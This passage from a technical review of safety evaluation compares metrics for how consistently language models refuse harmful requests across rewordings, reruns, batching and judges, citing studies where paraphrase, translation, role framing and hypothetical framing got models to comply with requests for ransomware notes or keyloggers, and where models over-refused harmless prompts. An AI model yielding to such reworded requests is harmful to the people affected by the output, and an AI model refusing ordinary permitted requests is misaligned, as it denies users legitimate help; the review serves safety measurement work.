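- New exposure: (1/n) Σᵢ (1 − uᵢ₁) maxⱼ uᵢⱼ = 50%. This is how often a request passes the canonical test but fails in another wording.

The worst single wording and the union rate differ only in the order of operations. For the worst single wording, the evaluator averages over requests and then takes the maximum over wordings. For the union rate, the evaluator takes the maximum for each request before averaging, so this rate can never be the lower of the two. Cao and colleagues' "worst prompt performance" is closer to the union rate, despite its name, because they find the worst paraphrase separately for each query.

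An evaluator could also count only the requests that fail every time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) does this with repeated runs, counting an attack as successful only if it works in all k of them. In the table, only the fourth request fails in every wording, so the same rule would give a rate of 25%, compared with a union rate of 75%. A paper might report either figure as its "attack success rate".

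### Scoring the stability of each request

The flip rate is the share of requests whose answers do not all have the same label:

flip rate = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[request i gets at least two different labels].

The symbol 1[…] is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The second and third requests meet the condition, so the flip rate is 50%. Larsen defined this score for repeated runs of one prompt, but it works equally well across different wordings of a request.

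Other researchers define flip rate differently. Heverin's flip rate is the share of rewordings that the model doesn't refuse, among requests it initially refused. In the table, these are the first three requests, and the model complies with three of their 12 rewordings, or 25%. *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (2026) counts changes relative to a baseline version of each request. With the canonical wording as the baseline, three of the 16 rewordings change the decision, or 19%. So the same 20 answers can produce a flip rate of 50%, 25% or 19%.

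Zhou and colleagues' mixed fraction is the share of requests that the model refuses in some wordings but not in others. If rᵢⱼ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise,

mixed fraction = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[0 < Σⱼ rᵢⱼ < m].

It is also 50% here. The model always refuses half of the remaining requests and never refuses the other half. With real data, the mixed fraction can exceed the union rate, because an answer that isn't a refusal can still be useless.

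The flip rate treats one dissenting answer out of five the same as two. The majority share, which Larsen calls the Safety Stability Index, separates them:

SSI(i) = maxc (nᵢc / m),

where nᵢc is the number of answers to request i with label c. It measures how dominant the model's usual decision is. The mean in the example is (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.85. With two labels and five wordings, 0.6 is the lowest possible score, so the third request is as unstable as this test can show. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its score is below 0.8, a threshold that would catch the third request but not the second.

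Heverin's Refusal Boundary Entropy measures how unpredictable the label is:

H(i) = − Σc pᵢc log₂ pᵢc,

where pᵢc is the share of answers to request i with label c, and a label that never occurs contributes 0. The mean in the example is (0 + 0.72 + 0.97 + 0) / 4 = 0.42 bits. With only two labels, entropy ranks individual requests in the same order as the majority share, so it adds little. With three labels, it adds more. Three refusals and two partial answers have a majority share of 0.6 and an entropy of 0.97 bits. If one of those partial answers becomes full compliance, the share is still 0.6 but the entropy rises to 1.37. (The maximum is 1 bit for two labels and log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, for three. Heverin also reports entropy as a fraction of this maximum.)

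Heverin calculated entropy both for each request and for all answers pooled. Only the per-request entropy measures stability. The pooled entropy of the 12 refusals and 8 compliances in the table is 0.97 bits, but much of that comes from differences between requests. A model that always refused half of its requests and always complied with the other half would have a pooled entropy of 1 bit, even though its decisions never changed with the wording.

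The model's responses to the fourth request are perfectly stable and always unsafe. This request has the same majority share (1) and entropy (0) as the first request, which the model always refuses. It also doesn't count towards the flip rate, the mixed fraction or new exposure. Anyone who reports these scores should therefore also report a pass rate.

All of these scores concern one request at a time. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (2024) proposed one score for sensitivity to rephrasing and another for consistency between different items of the same class. For refusals, the consistency score could reveal that a model treats two equally harmful requests differently.

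### Why the counts can rank models differently

Suppose we test three models on 100 requests, each worded in five ways. Model D fails on the same 20 requests in every wording. Model E fails on 10 requests in each wording, but never on the same request twice. Model F fails on 30 requests in one wording and on none in the other four.

| Model | Mean failure rate | Worst single wording | Union rate |
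|---|---|---|---|
| D | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| E | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| F | 6% | 30% | 30% |

Model F is the safest by the mean, Model E by the worst single wording, and Model D by the union rate. Model F does badly on only one of the five wordings, which the mean partly hides. Model E, like Model B earlier, fails on different requests with each wording, which only the union rate shows. The ranking of real models can also depend on the measure. In Zhou and colleagues' data, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a lower mean unsafe rate than DeepSeek-V3 (10% against 16%) but a higher union rate (28% against 25%). *State of What Art?* (2024) found that models' rankings on ordinary language tasks often changed when scores covered many paraphrases instead of only the benchmark's original instructions.

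Adding a wording can never lower the union rate, because a request that has received one unsafe answer stays counted however many safe answers follow. In the four-request example, the union rate is 25% after the first wording, 50% after the second, third and fourth, and 75% after the fifth. A union rate over 25 wordings is therefore not comparable with one over five.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe the same problem with repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, which is 98% when p = 1% and K = 392. They took the figure of 392 from a published comparison that gave one attack 392 attempts per request and another only one. The first attack scored 89% and the second 31%, but this doesn't show that the first was better.

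Different wordings of one request are not independent attempts, though. If each answer in the example had an independent 40% chance of being unsafe, the expected union rate would be 92%. The actual rate is 75% because the failures are concentrated in the fourth request.

To see how quickly the union grows, Zhou and colleagues calculate coverage, the average share of the full union found with a smaller number of wordings. They average over every possible choice of wordings, so the order doesn't matter. In the example, coverage is 53% for one wording, 70% for two, 83% for three and 93% for four. It is 100% for five by definition, so a sixth wording could still add to the union.

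More wordings also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, the judge marked 43 of the 314 answers that human annotators had labelled safe as unsafe. All 43 were clear refusals followed by harmless related material, such as advice on prevention. If a judge made independent errors at this rate (14%), 52% of the requests that a model always refused would still be flagged for at least one of five wordings, and so be counted in the union. Real errors probably cluster on certain requests, which would lower this figure. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying the measured success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. It also recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request, which seems the better safeguard for a union because it checks each request individually.

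Finally, an evaluator should not treat five answers to one request as five independent observations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the fact that related questions tend to get similar scores. In the example, the mean failure rate is 40%, with a standard error of 11 percentage points if all 20 answers are treated as independent and 19 if they are clustered by request. For the union rate, Zhou and colleagues resampled whole requests, keeping all wordings of each request together.

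### The Confusion Index

*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* proposes three scores for harmless prompts that a model refuses. The evaluator takes each refused prompt r and finds the five accepted prompts with the most similar sentence vectors. Each accepted prompt a then gets a confusion score:

CS(a, r) = 0.4 × drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast.

Drift is the average distance between the vectors of matching tokens in the two prompts. Probability shift is the average difference between the probabilities that the model assigns to those tokens. Perplexity is high when the model finds a prompt's text hard to predict, and the contrast is the difference between the two prompts' perplexities, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weights came from a search over possible settings. The three scores are:

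- Confusion Index: CI(r) = (1/5) Σₐ CS(a, r), averaged over all refused prompts. This is how differently the model processes refused prompts and their nearest accepted neighbours.
- Confusion Rate: the share of refused prompts with CI(r) ≥ 0.75. This is how common large differences are among the refusals.
- Confusion Depth: the standard deviation of CI(r) over the refused prompts. This is how much the differences vary from one refusal to another.

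A pair with a drift of 0.5, a probability shift of 0.2 and a perplexity contrast of 0.8 has a confusion score of 0.62. If a model refuses two prompts, with indices of 0.62 and 0.82, its overall Confusion Index is 0.72, its Confusion Rate is 50% and its Confusion Depth is 0.10. All of these measures depend on the model's token vectors and probabilities, so the evaluator cannot calculate them from a table of R's and C's.

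A high Confusion Index doesn't prove that the model's decision flipped. The evaluator searches all the accepted prompts in the dataset, not just the paraphrases of r, and the scoring procedure sets no minimum similarity. If a model refused every paraphrase of a harmless request, each one would still get a score from its nearest neighbours among the accepted prompts for other requests. Those neighbours would probably differ more from r, which could raise the index even though the model's decision was stable. To check whether a model contradicts itself, an evaluator should first calculate the flip rate within each group of paraphrases.

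## Separating instability from sampling and judging noise

The scores in the previous section count every label change across the wordings of a request. Some of those changes would have happened without any rewording, because a model can refuse a prompt on one run and help on the next, and a judge can label the same answer differently the second time. To measure the effect of wording, an evaluator first needs the noise floor, which is the rate of label changes when the wording stays the same.

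### Why the same prompt can get different labels

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a score z, and the server converts the scores into probabilities:

P(token k) = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where T is the temperature. The server then draws a token at random, using a sequence of random numbers that depends on a starting value called the seed. Suppose a model can begin its answer with either "Sorry" or "Sure", and the score for "Sorry" is higher by 2. The model will begin with "Sure" 12% of the time at temperature 1, 5% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.3. At temperature 0, the server always takes the token with the highest score, so the seed makes no difference.

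At temperature 0, a prompt should in theory get the same answer every time, but it often doesn't. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 blog post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the variation to this effect. Servers process many users' requests together in batches and split up the sums differently depending on the batch size, so a prompt can get slightly different token scores when the server is busy.

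These differences are tiny, but they can change which token ranks first when the top two are almost tied (*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, 2026). Everything the model writes afterwards then builds on a different token. Earlier research summarised in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that the type and number of GPUs, and the precision of the stored numbers, can also change the output. Fixing the seed prevents none of these changes because it controls only the random draw (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

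Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. These routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, an improved version took 42 seconds to do what the standard software did in 26.

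The labels from a language-model judge vary for the same reasons. According to earlier studies cited in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), judges repeat their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models decide which of two answers was better, 50 times for each of 29 questions. At temperature 1, about 14% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict. Temperature 0 reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it. The test was hard because Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality and shuffled their order, and one of the judges tended to favour whichever came first. Distinguishing a refusal from an answer that gives full instructions should usually be easier.

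### Measuring and subtracting the noise floor

To measure the noise floor, the evaluator runs each canonical prompt as many times as there are wordings, keeping the model, settings, server and judge the same, and calculates the score in the same way as for the rewordings. The evaluator then sends one saved answer to the judge several times to measure how much of the noise floor comes from the judge.

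Suppose an evaluator does all this for 100 requests, collecting five labels for each request every time:

| What the evaluator repeats | Requests whose label changes |
|---|---|
| Judging one saved answer | 2 |
| Running the canonical prompt and judging each answer | 5 |
| Running five different wordings and judging each answer | 12 |

The noise floor is 5%, with about 2 percentage points from the judge and 3 from sampling the model. Subtracting this from the 12% leaves 7 points attributable to the wording.

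The number of runs has to match because extra runs, like extra wordings in a union rate, give a label more chances to change. If a prompt gets an unsafe answer with probability p on each run, independently, the chance of at least one flip in m runs is

1 − pᵐ − (1 − p)ᵐ.

For p = 10%, the chance that the runs don't all give the same result is 18% for two runs, 41% for five and 88% for 20. An evaluator who compared flips across five wordings with flips across only two repeats of the same wording would attribute to the wording some flips that came from the extra runs.

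Subtraction also gives only a net figure. A request that already flips when the evaluator repeats the canonical prompt cannot add to the difference, even if one rewording raises its chance of an unsafe answer from 10% to 90%. Comparing how often each version of a request gets an unsafe answer is therefore better above temperature 0. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for yes-or-no medical questions. They drew ten answers to each original question and ten to an altered version, pooled the 20, and split them at random into two new groups of ten. They repeated the split 10,000 times to see how often it produced an average difference as large as the real one. If it rarely did, the alteration had an effect beyond sampling noise.

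Whether an effect passes this test depends on both its size and how noisy the model is. In one of their tasks, swapping the patient's gender shifted the answers of 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models by almost the same amount. Only the larger model's shift was statistically significant, because its answers varied less than half as much by chance.

Rerunning the same prompt provides a baseline for testing whether wording matters at all, but testing whether one kind of change matters more than others requires comparing it with other changes. Yang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of medical questions when they swapped the patient's gender and 14.1% when they merely paraphrased a sentence, so the first figure alone could be mistaken for gender bias. Someone who claims that translation in particular weakens refusals should likewise compare translations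 with ordinary paraphrases.

The noise floor also misses any judging error that depends on the wording. Repeats of an English prompt normally produce English answers, so they won't reveal whether a judge mislabels Chinese ones. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were inconsistent when they rated translations and paraphrases of the same answer, which is another reason to check the judge on each kind of rewording.

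### Flips without any rewording

Larsen measured how often refusals change when only the seed and temperature do. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful prompts 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1). Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, labelled all 70,080 answers as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The paper's October 2026 version, which revises some of the original figures, gives these results:

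| Model | Prompts with at least one flip in 20 runs | Prompts with a majority share below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 12.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 11.8% |

The average flip rate of 24.9% comes from pooling runs at four temperatures, which few users would do. With five runs at a single temperature, the average was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Even at temperature 0, the rate for individual models ranged from about 5% to 12%.

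The most unstable prompts were mostly requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics or passages from books. In the paper's first version, one such prompt got two refusals, 11 partial answers and seven full ones. The right response is not obvious, since quoting a line may be fine even if reproducing the whole song is not. A flip rate that depends heavily on these prompts is weak evidence of how steadily a model refuses to help with violence or fraud.

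Part of the instability also depends on the judge. Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the answers of two of the models. It agreed with the first judge, Claude, on 89.1% of 35,005 answers. Llama labelled 940 answers as refusals that Claude labelled as full compliance, while the reverse happened only six times. As a result, the measured rate of full compliance for the same answers was 5.6% with Llama and 8.3% with Claude.

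Running one judge repeatedly would not have revealed this, because a judge can be consistently too strict or too lenient. Claude disagreed with itself on only 0.44% of pairs of identical answers from Llama 3.1 8B, and on 3.61% of those from Qwen 2.5. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for uses of AI in the German public sector, similarly found that quality scores for the same answer varied two to four times as much between judges as between runs of one judge.

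When Larsen kept only the answers on which both judges agreed, the flip rate for the two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. As Larsen warns, this difference is not an estimate of judge noise, because the filter also removes truly borderline answers and keeps any errors the judges share. It also leaves some prompts with fewer answers, and so fewer chances to flip.

Flips matter for misuse as well as for measurement, because a user can keep asking. For the 454 combinations of prompt and model with at least one fully compliant answer, Larsen estimates that a user would need a median of two attempts to get one. About half of these combinations therefore produced full compliance in at least half of their runs, so in many of them the model didn't usually refuse. Larsen nevertheless presents the estimate as a weakness even in prompts that the models usually refuse.

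### The effect of other requests in the batch

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether batching alone can flip a refusal. In the first of four studies, three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters answered the same prompts at temperature 0 in batches of different sizes. The label assigned by an automatic scorer changed in 0.51% of comparisons for safety prompts and 0.14% for ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions. This suggested that batching affected safety more than other behaviour.

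A single reviewer read 63 of the apparent flips and judged only 17 to be genuine and the rest to be scoring errors, such as when the model had refused in different words. Correcting for these errors lowered the flip rate to about 0.16%, although nobody checked the reviewer's decisions.

The apparent difference between safety prompts and other questions didn't generalise. Across 15 models, safety labels flipped about as often as the others (0.94 times the rate). More flips went from help to refusal (159) than from refusal to help (81). Flip rates ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models, with no detectable connection to the type of safety training. Kadadekar found that the best predictor of a model's flip rate was how often batching changed its text at all, with a correlation of 0.91. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, since an automatic scorer can't change its label unless the text changes.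 The measure is still useful because comparing texts takes little compute and doesn't require a judge.

A third study tested whether it matters which other requests are in the batch. It found no overall effect, but it could not have detected one smaller than 4.7 percentage points, and Kadadekar could confirm that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases. Of the 31 flips that occurred, 28 were towards unsafe answers. That is a reason to run a larger test, but 31 flips are too few to justify changing how servers group requests.

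The last study gives the clearest evidence about the cause. Kadadekar reran 55 cases that had seemed to flip. With the standard software, 22 flipped. With routines whose results do not depend on batch size, like those from Thinking Machines, none flipped and none of the texts changed. The test covered one type of chip, one version of the software and three small models, so it doesn't establish that batching explains flips elsewhere.

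An effect of this size hardly matters for most tests. A rate of 0.16% would produce less than one flip in 370 requests. The most fragile model's rate of 2.39% would produce about nine, enough to distort a small difference between two wordings.

### Two conflicting results at temperature 0

Zhou and colleagues measured their noise floor by running each of their 370 canonical prompts five times at temperature 0. None of the prompts went from a safe label to an unsafe one, on either of the two models they tested. Larsen also used five runs at temperature 0, but found that 5–12% of prompts flipped. The studies differed in almost everything else:

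| | Larsen | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Four open models, 7–12 billion parameters | GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 |
| Labels | Refusal, partial or full compliance | Unsafe compliance: yes or no |
| Judge | Claude 3.5 Haiku at temperature 1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature 0 |
| Serving | Own server, batches of 32 | Developers' batch services |
| Longest answer | 512 tokens | 256 tokens |
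| Copyright requests | Yes | No |

Using three labels instead of two explains some of the gap. Merging partial compliance with one of the other labels lowered Larsen's overall flip rate by 29% or 54%, depending on which label it was merged with. If the average of 7.8% at temperature 0 fell in the same proportion, it would still be 3.6–5.6%, or 13 to 21 flips in 370 prompts rather than none.

Judge noise may account for more of the flips. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to 154 of the prompts, yet Claude, the judge, gave mixed labels for nine of them. The judge therefore caused at least nine of Qwen's 81 flips. If it was just as inconsistent on the remaining prompts, it would have caused about 51 of the 81. This is a rough guess, because identical answers may be easier or harder to label than varied ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, Claude gave mixed labels for only one of 643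 prompts with identical answers, so judge noise seems to depend heavily on which model's answers Claude is labelling.

The serving set-up is a less likely explanation. Identical text on every repeat would explain a floor of zero, but 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeats differed in wording, even though their labels stayed the same. The labels may have stayed the same because these models had a firmer tendency to refuse or comply, because the prompts were more clear-cut without copyright requests, or because the shorter limit cut answers off before they diverged in a way that would change the label. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so the data can't separate them.

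The two results are therefore compatible, and neither gives a general noise floor for language models. A flip rate depends on the model, prompts, labels, judge and server, so a report should specify all of these next to the number and shouldn't borrow a noise floor from another study. Zhou and colleagues measured a noise floor for only two of their five models, so they have none to subtract for the other three. For the two they measured, the 95% confidence interval for each floor extends to 1.0%, well below the 9.2% and 6.2% new exposure they found from rewording.

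### How many repeats a test needs

Larsen checked how often a small number of runs gives the same label as the majority of five runs at the same temperature, using the Llama 3.1 8B answers:

| Temperature | One run | Three runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

Larsen pooled all four temperatures and measured how often smaller numbers of runs matched the majority result of 20 runs. One run matched it 92.5% of the time, three runs 95.1% and ten runs 97.8%.

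Larsen recommends one run at temperature 0, three at 0.3 and five at 0.7 or 1 for agreement above 97% at a fixed temperature. The first two recommendations seem reasonable for this model, but the data can't show that five runs are enough at higher temperatures, because five runs always agree with the majority of the same five runs. If a prompt gets an unsafe answer 30% of the time, the majority of five runs will still be unsafe 16% of the time. With 11 runs, this falls to 8%. Yagubyan found that a judge needed 11 repeats on average for its majority to match its 50-run verdict with 95% probability.

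If the aim is only to estimate a pass rate, more prompts may be a better use of the budget than more repeats. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score into two parts:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

Data variance comes from differences between prompts, and prediction variance comes from differences between runs of the same prompt. Suppose Model G always answers 5% of prompts unsafely and always refuses the rest, while Model H has a 5% chance of answering any prompt unsafely on each run. With 100 prompts and one run each, both pass rates have a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Ten runs per prompt reduce the standard error to 0.7 points for Model H but leave it at 2.2 for Model G, because all of Model G's variance is between prompts.

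Repeats also can't average out the effects of the choice of temperature, model or scoring method, as *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out. A test at temperature 0 takes little compute and gives steady results, but if users get answers at temperature 1, the evaluator needs to test at that temperature too.

At temperature 0, one run of each wording is probably enough, along with about five repeats of the canonical prompt to measure the noise floor. At 0.3, three runs of each wording are a sensible minimum. At 0.7 or above, five are the minimum and about ten would be better. With five wordings and ten runs of each, 370 requests produce 18,500 answers to label, compared with 1,850 for a single run of each. The evaluator should calculate the share of unsafe answers for each wording before comparing wordings, because counting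 a request as unsafe if any of its 50 answers is unsafe would mix the effect of rewording with the effect of asking again.

These numbers are for finding a model's usual decision. Finding an occasional unsafe answer takes more runs. If a prompt produces an unsafe answer 10% of the time, an evaluator needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

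## What rewording harmful and harmless requests reveals

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro look about equally safe when an evaluator tries only one wording of each harmful request. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, Flash gave unsafe answers to 56 of the 370 canonical prompts and Pro to 55. After four more wordings of each request, the number of requests that had drawn at least one unsafe answer rose to 76 for Flash and 103 for Pro. Flash mostly failed on the same requests again, like Model A in the opening example, whereas Pro failed on many new ones, like Model B.

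### Five wordings of 370 harmful requests

The other three models also gave unsafe answers to more requests as the number of wordings grew. The table shows the share of requests with an unsafe answer. The "average" column is the mean of the rates Zhou and colleagues report for the five wordings.

| Model | Canonical wording | Average of five wordings | Worst single wording | Union rate | New exposure |
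|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 8.8% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 5.8% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.9% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 10.2% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 6.2% |

The most dangerous wording varied by model. Translation into Chinese raised GPT-4o-mini's unsafe rate from 7.6% to 13.5%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 14.9% to 7.8%. Indirect questions lowered DeepSeek-V3's rate from 18.9% to 6.8%, although some of that drop probably came from questions that had lost their harmful intent. The average unsafe rate across the five models stayed between 8% and 13% for every wording.

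Zhou and colleagues compared each of the four rewordings with the canonical prompt for each model, making 20 comparisons. Six differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Five were reductions in unsafe responses, and the other was an increase for GPT-4o-mini on Chinese prompts, where 24 requests went from safe to unsafe and two went the other way. These tests could easily miss a real effect, because only 26 requests changed label in the median comparison, and a test of that size is likely to detect a difference only if nearly four-fifths of the changes go in the same direction.

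The union rate exceeded the rate for the worst single wording by 3.3 to 12.9 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues stress that the 95% confidence interval for this excess lies above zero for all five models. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the union rate can't be the lower of the two and a handful of failures outside the worst wording would be enough to keep the interval above zero. The size of the excess, 12 requests for GPT-4o-mini and 48 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, is more informative.

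Changes in meaning explain little of the new exposure. When Zhou and colleagues dropped the rewordings that lost the original intent, Gemini 2.5 Pro's union rate fell from 27.8% to 25.9%, and the rates for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 did not change. They also checked whether the result depended on their translation tools, which produced every rewording except the indirect questions. The indirect questions alone added between 1.1 and 4.6 points of new exposure in the three models with reported figures.

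Judging errors are harder to rule out. A human annotator labelled 185 of the answers without seeing the judge's labels, and the two agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 for unsafe compliance (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Kappa was 0.92 for English answers and just over 0.8 for Chinese and mixed-language ones. A second judge, GPT-4o, gave the same safety label as the first on 95.2% of 250 answers, but most of the answers were clearly safe, which inflates that figure. One judge flagged 21 answers as unsafe and the other flagged 19, and the agreement rate implies that they had only 14 in common. Some of the new exposure may therefore come from borderline answers.

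The noise floor of zero may not hold for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest new exposure, because the floor was measured only for two other models. Zhou and colleagues themselves acknowledge that they used only single-turn conversations in English and Chinese and had one human annotator.

On average across the models, an evaluator using one of the five wordings would find 53% of the union, rising to 73% with two, 85% with three and 93% with four. Coverage with one wording ranged from 37% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 68% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhou and colleagues suggest a budget of roughly three wordings, which is reasonable as a minimum. However, the fifth wording still added 7% of the union, so the total had not levelled off, and an evaluator using three wordings might find a much smaller share of what 25 would find.

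### Twenty-five variants of each refused request

Heverin did use 25 variants per request, on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The base prompts asked for items such as ransomware notes, malware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what someone types), and the models had refused all of them in their original wording. There were five families of variants:

- Role framing gave the model an identity, such as a researcher.
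- Magnitude scaling changed the scope or level of detail.
- Constraint insertion added limits, such as asking for a non-operational description.
- Conditional framing made the request hypothetical.
- Abstraction pressure asked for concepts instead of procedures.

Heverin labelled the answers by hand and called any answer other than a refusal an escape.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Variants that escaped refusal | 71 of 1,625 (4.4%) | 87 of 1,649 (5.3%) |
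| Base prompts with at least one escape | 18 of 65 (27.7%) | 21 of 66 (31.8%) |
| Expected share of base prompts if escapes were independent | 67% | 74% |

The last row comes from the formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)²⁵, with p set to the escape rate in the first row. The actual shares are less than half as large because the escapes were concentrated in fewer than a third of the prompts, which had about four each.

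Failures also clustered in the data of Zhou and colleagues. If failures had been independent across wordings, the union rates would have been 26–58% instead of the observed 12–28%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the strongest clustering, with a union rate of 20.5% where independence would give about 53%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the weakest, with 27.8% against about 42%. Even Pro's failures overlapped more than independence would predict, unlike those of Model B, which never fell on the same request twice.

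Clustering is good news because it means a model can refuse most harmful requests in every wording anyone tries, even though rewording can make it comply with a minority of them.

In Heverin's data, the item requested mattered more than the type of variant. For ransomware notes, 16% of variants escaped refusal with GPT-4o and 24% with GPT-4.1, while no variants requesting malware code did with either model. These figures probably come from few base prompts, because the category rates are hard to reconcile with the overall rates unless most prompts belonged to a fourth category of other and mixed items, where the escape rates were 4.4% and 5.1%. The difference between notes and code is plausible but needs to be tested on a larger sample.

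#### Did the variants change the request?

Three of the five families (magnitude scaling, constraint insertion and abstraction pressure) can soften the request, but softened requests can't account for all of the escapes. The chi-square statistic grows as results differ more between families. If every GPT-4o escape had come from those three families, and each family had supplied a fifth of the variants, the statistic would have been at least 49. Heverin reports 20.5, so some escapes must have come from role framing or conditional framing.

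Partial answers don't explain most of the escapes either, since they made up only 16 of GPT-4o's 71 and 28 of GPT-4.1's 87. In the rest, Heverin judged that the model had provided the requested item or enough detail to create it. But full compliance may have been harmless when a variant asked only for a general description.

A more serious weakness is that Heverin did not rerun the original prompts. Larsen's small open models changed their label on about a quarter of prompts over 20 runs without any rewording, which is not far below the 28% and 32% here. The models and prompts were different, so this comparison doesn't show that chance caused the escapes. But without reruns of the original prompts, nobody can say how many escapes were due to the new wording. The clustering is real either way, since it concerns which prompts had escapes, whatever the cause.

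### Harmless requests flip too

Zhou and colleagues tested whether rewording only weakens refusals, which would make models more willing to help with harmless requests as well as harmful ones. They applied the same rewordings to 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. They then counted new over-refusals, which are prompts that a model answered in the canonical wording but refused in at least one rewording.

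| Model | New exposure, harmful requests | New over-refusal, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.2% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.4% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.2% | 18.0% |

Rewording can change how models respond to both harmful and harmless requests, and a model that is stable on one kind may not be stable on the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had the lowest new exposure of the five models but the second-highest new over-refusal.

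The prompts in the two columns differ in topic, and the noise floor comes from the harmful ones, so it doesn't show how often the response to a harmless prompt would flip on a rerun. Translating XSTest prompts into another language and back may also change their meaning, since many of them depend on a word with a second, innocent meaning. For example, a question about killing a Python process could become a question about killing a snake.

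XSTest may be dated. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six recent models on thousands of prompts from ten public benchmarks, and describes the classic over-refusal benchmarks as close to saturated, with little difference left between models. It ran each prompt once, as written. The result suggests that models now rarely refuse the harmless prompts in these benchmarks as originally worded, but doesn't show whether newer models would also answer reworded versions.

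How much a harmless rewording matters depends on the model. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) added a sentence to each request saying who it came from, such as a lawyer, and then tried a paraphrase of that sentence. On 200 requests in the category with the most refusals, a Llama model refused 12 with one version and 11 with the other. The Apertus model refused 34 with the original and 57 with the paraphrase. These are totals, so some requests could have flipped in opposite directions, even for Llama.

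### Equal refusal rates with different confusion scores

*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* examines harmless requests on a larger scale. Its dataset, ParaGuard, starts from 2,000 prompts taken from three over-refusal benchmarks and adds paraphrases of each, for a total of 10,724 prompts. Three of the models in the study refused almost the same share of them:

| Model | Refused prompts | Refusal rate | Mean Confusion Index | Confusion Rate |
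|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 499 | 4.65% | 0.737 | 40.88% |
| Mistral Nemo | 517 | 4.81% | 0.715 | 20.70% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 500 | 4.66% | 0.670 | 0.40% |

At the 0.75 threshold, the Confusion Rate corresponds to 204 refusals for Mistral 7B and two for Qwen 3 8B. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* concludes that a refusal rate shows how often a model refuses but not how consistently. This is logically correct. If Mistral 7B's 499 refusals covered every wording of fewer than 100 requests, its decisions would be perfectly stable. If they covered one wording each of 499 requests, about a quarter of the 2,000 requests would have mixed decisions.

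The Confusion Rates don't show which of these is closer to the truth. A flip rate within each group of paraphrases would, but the paper doesn't report one.

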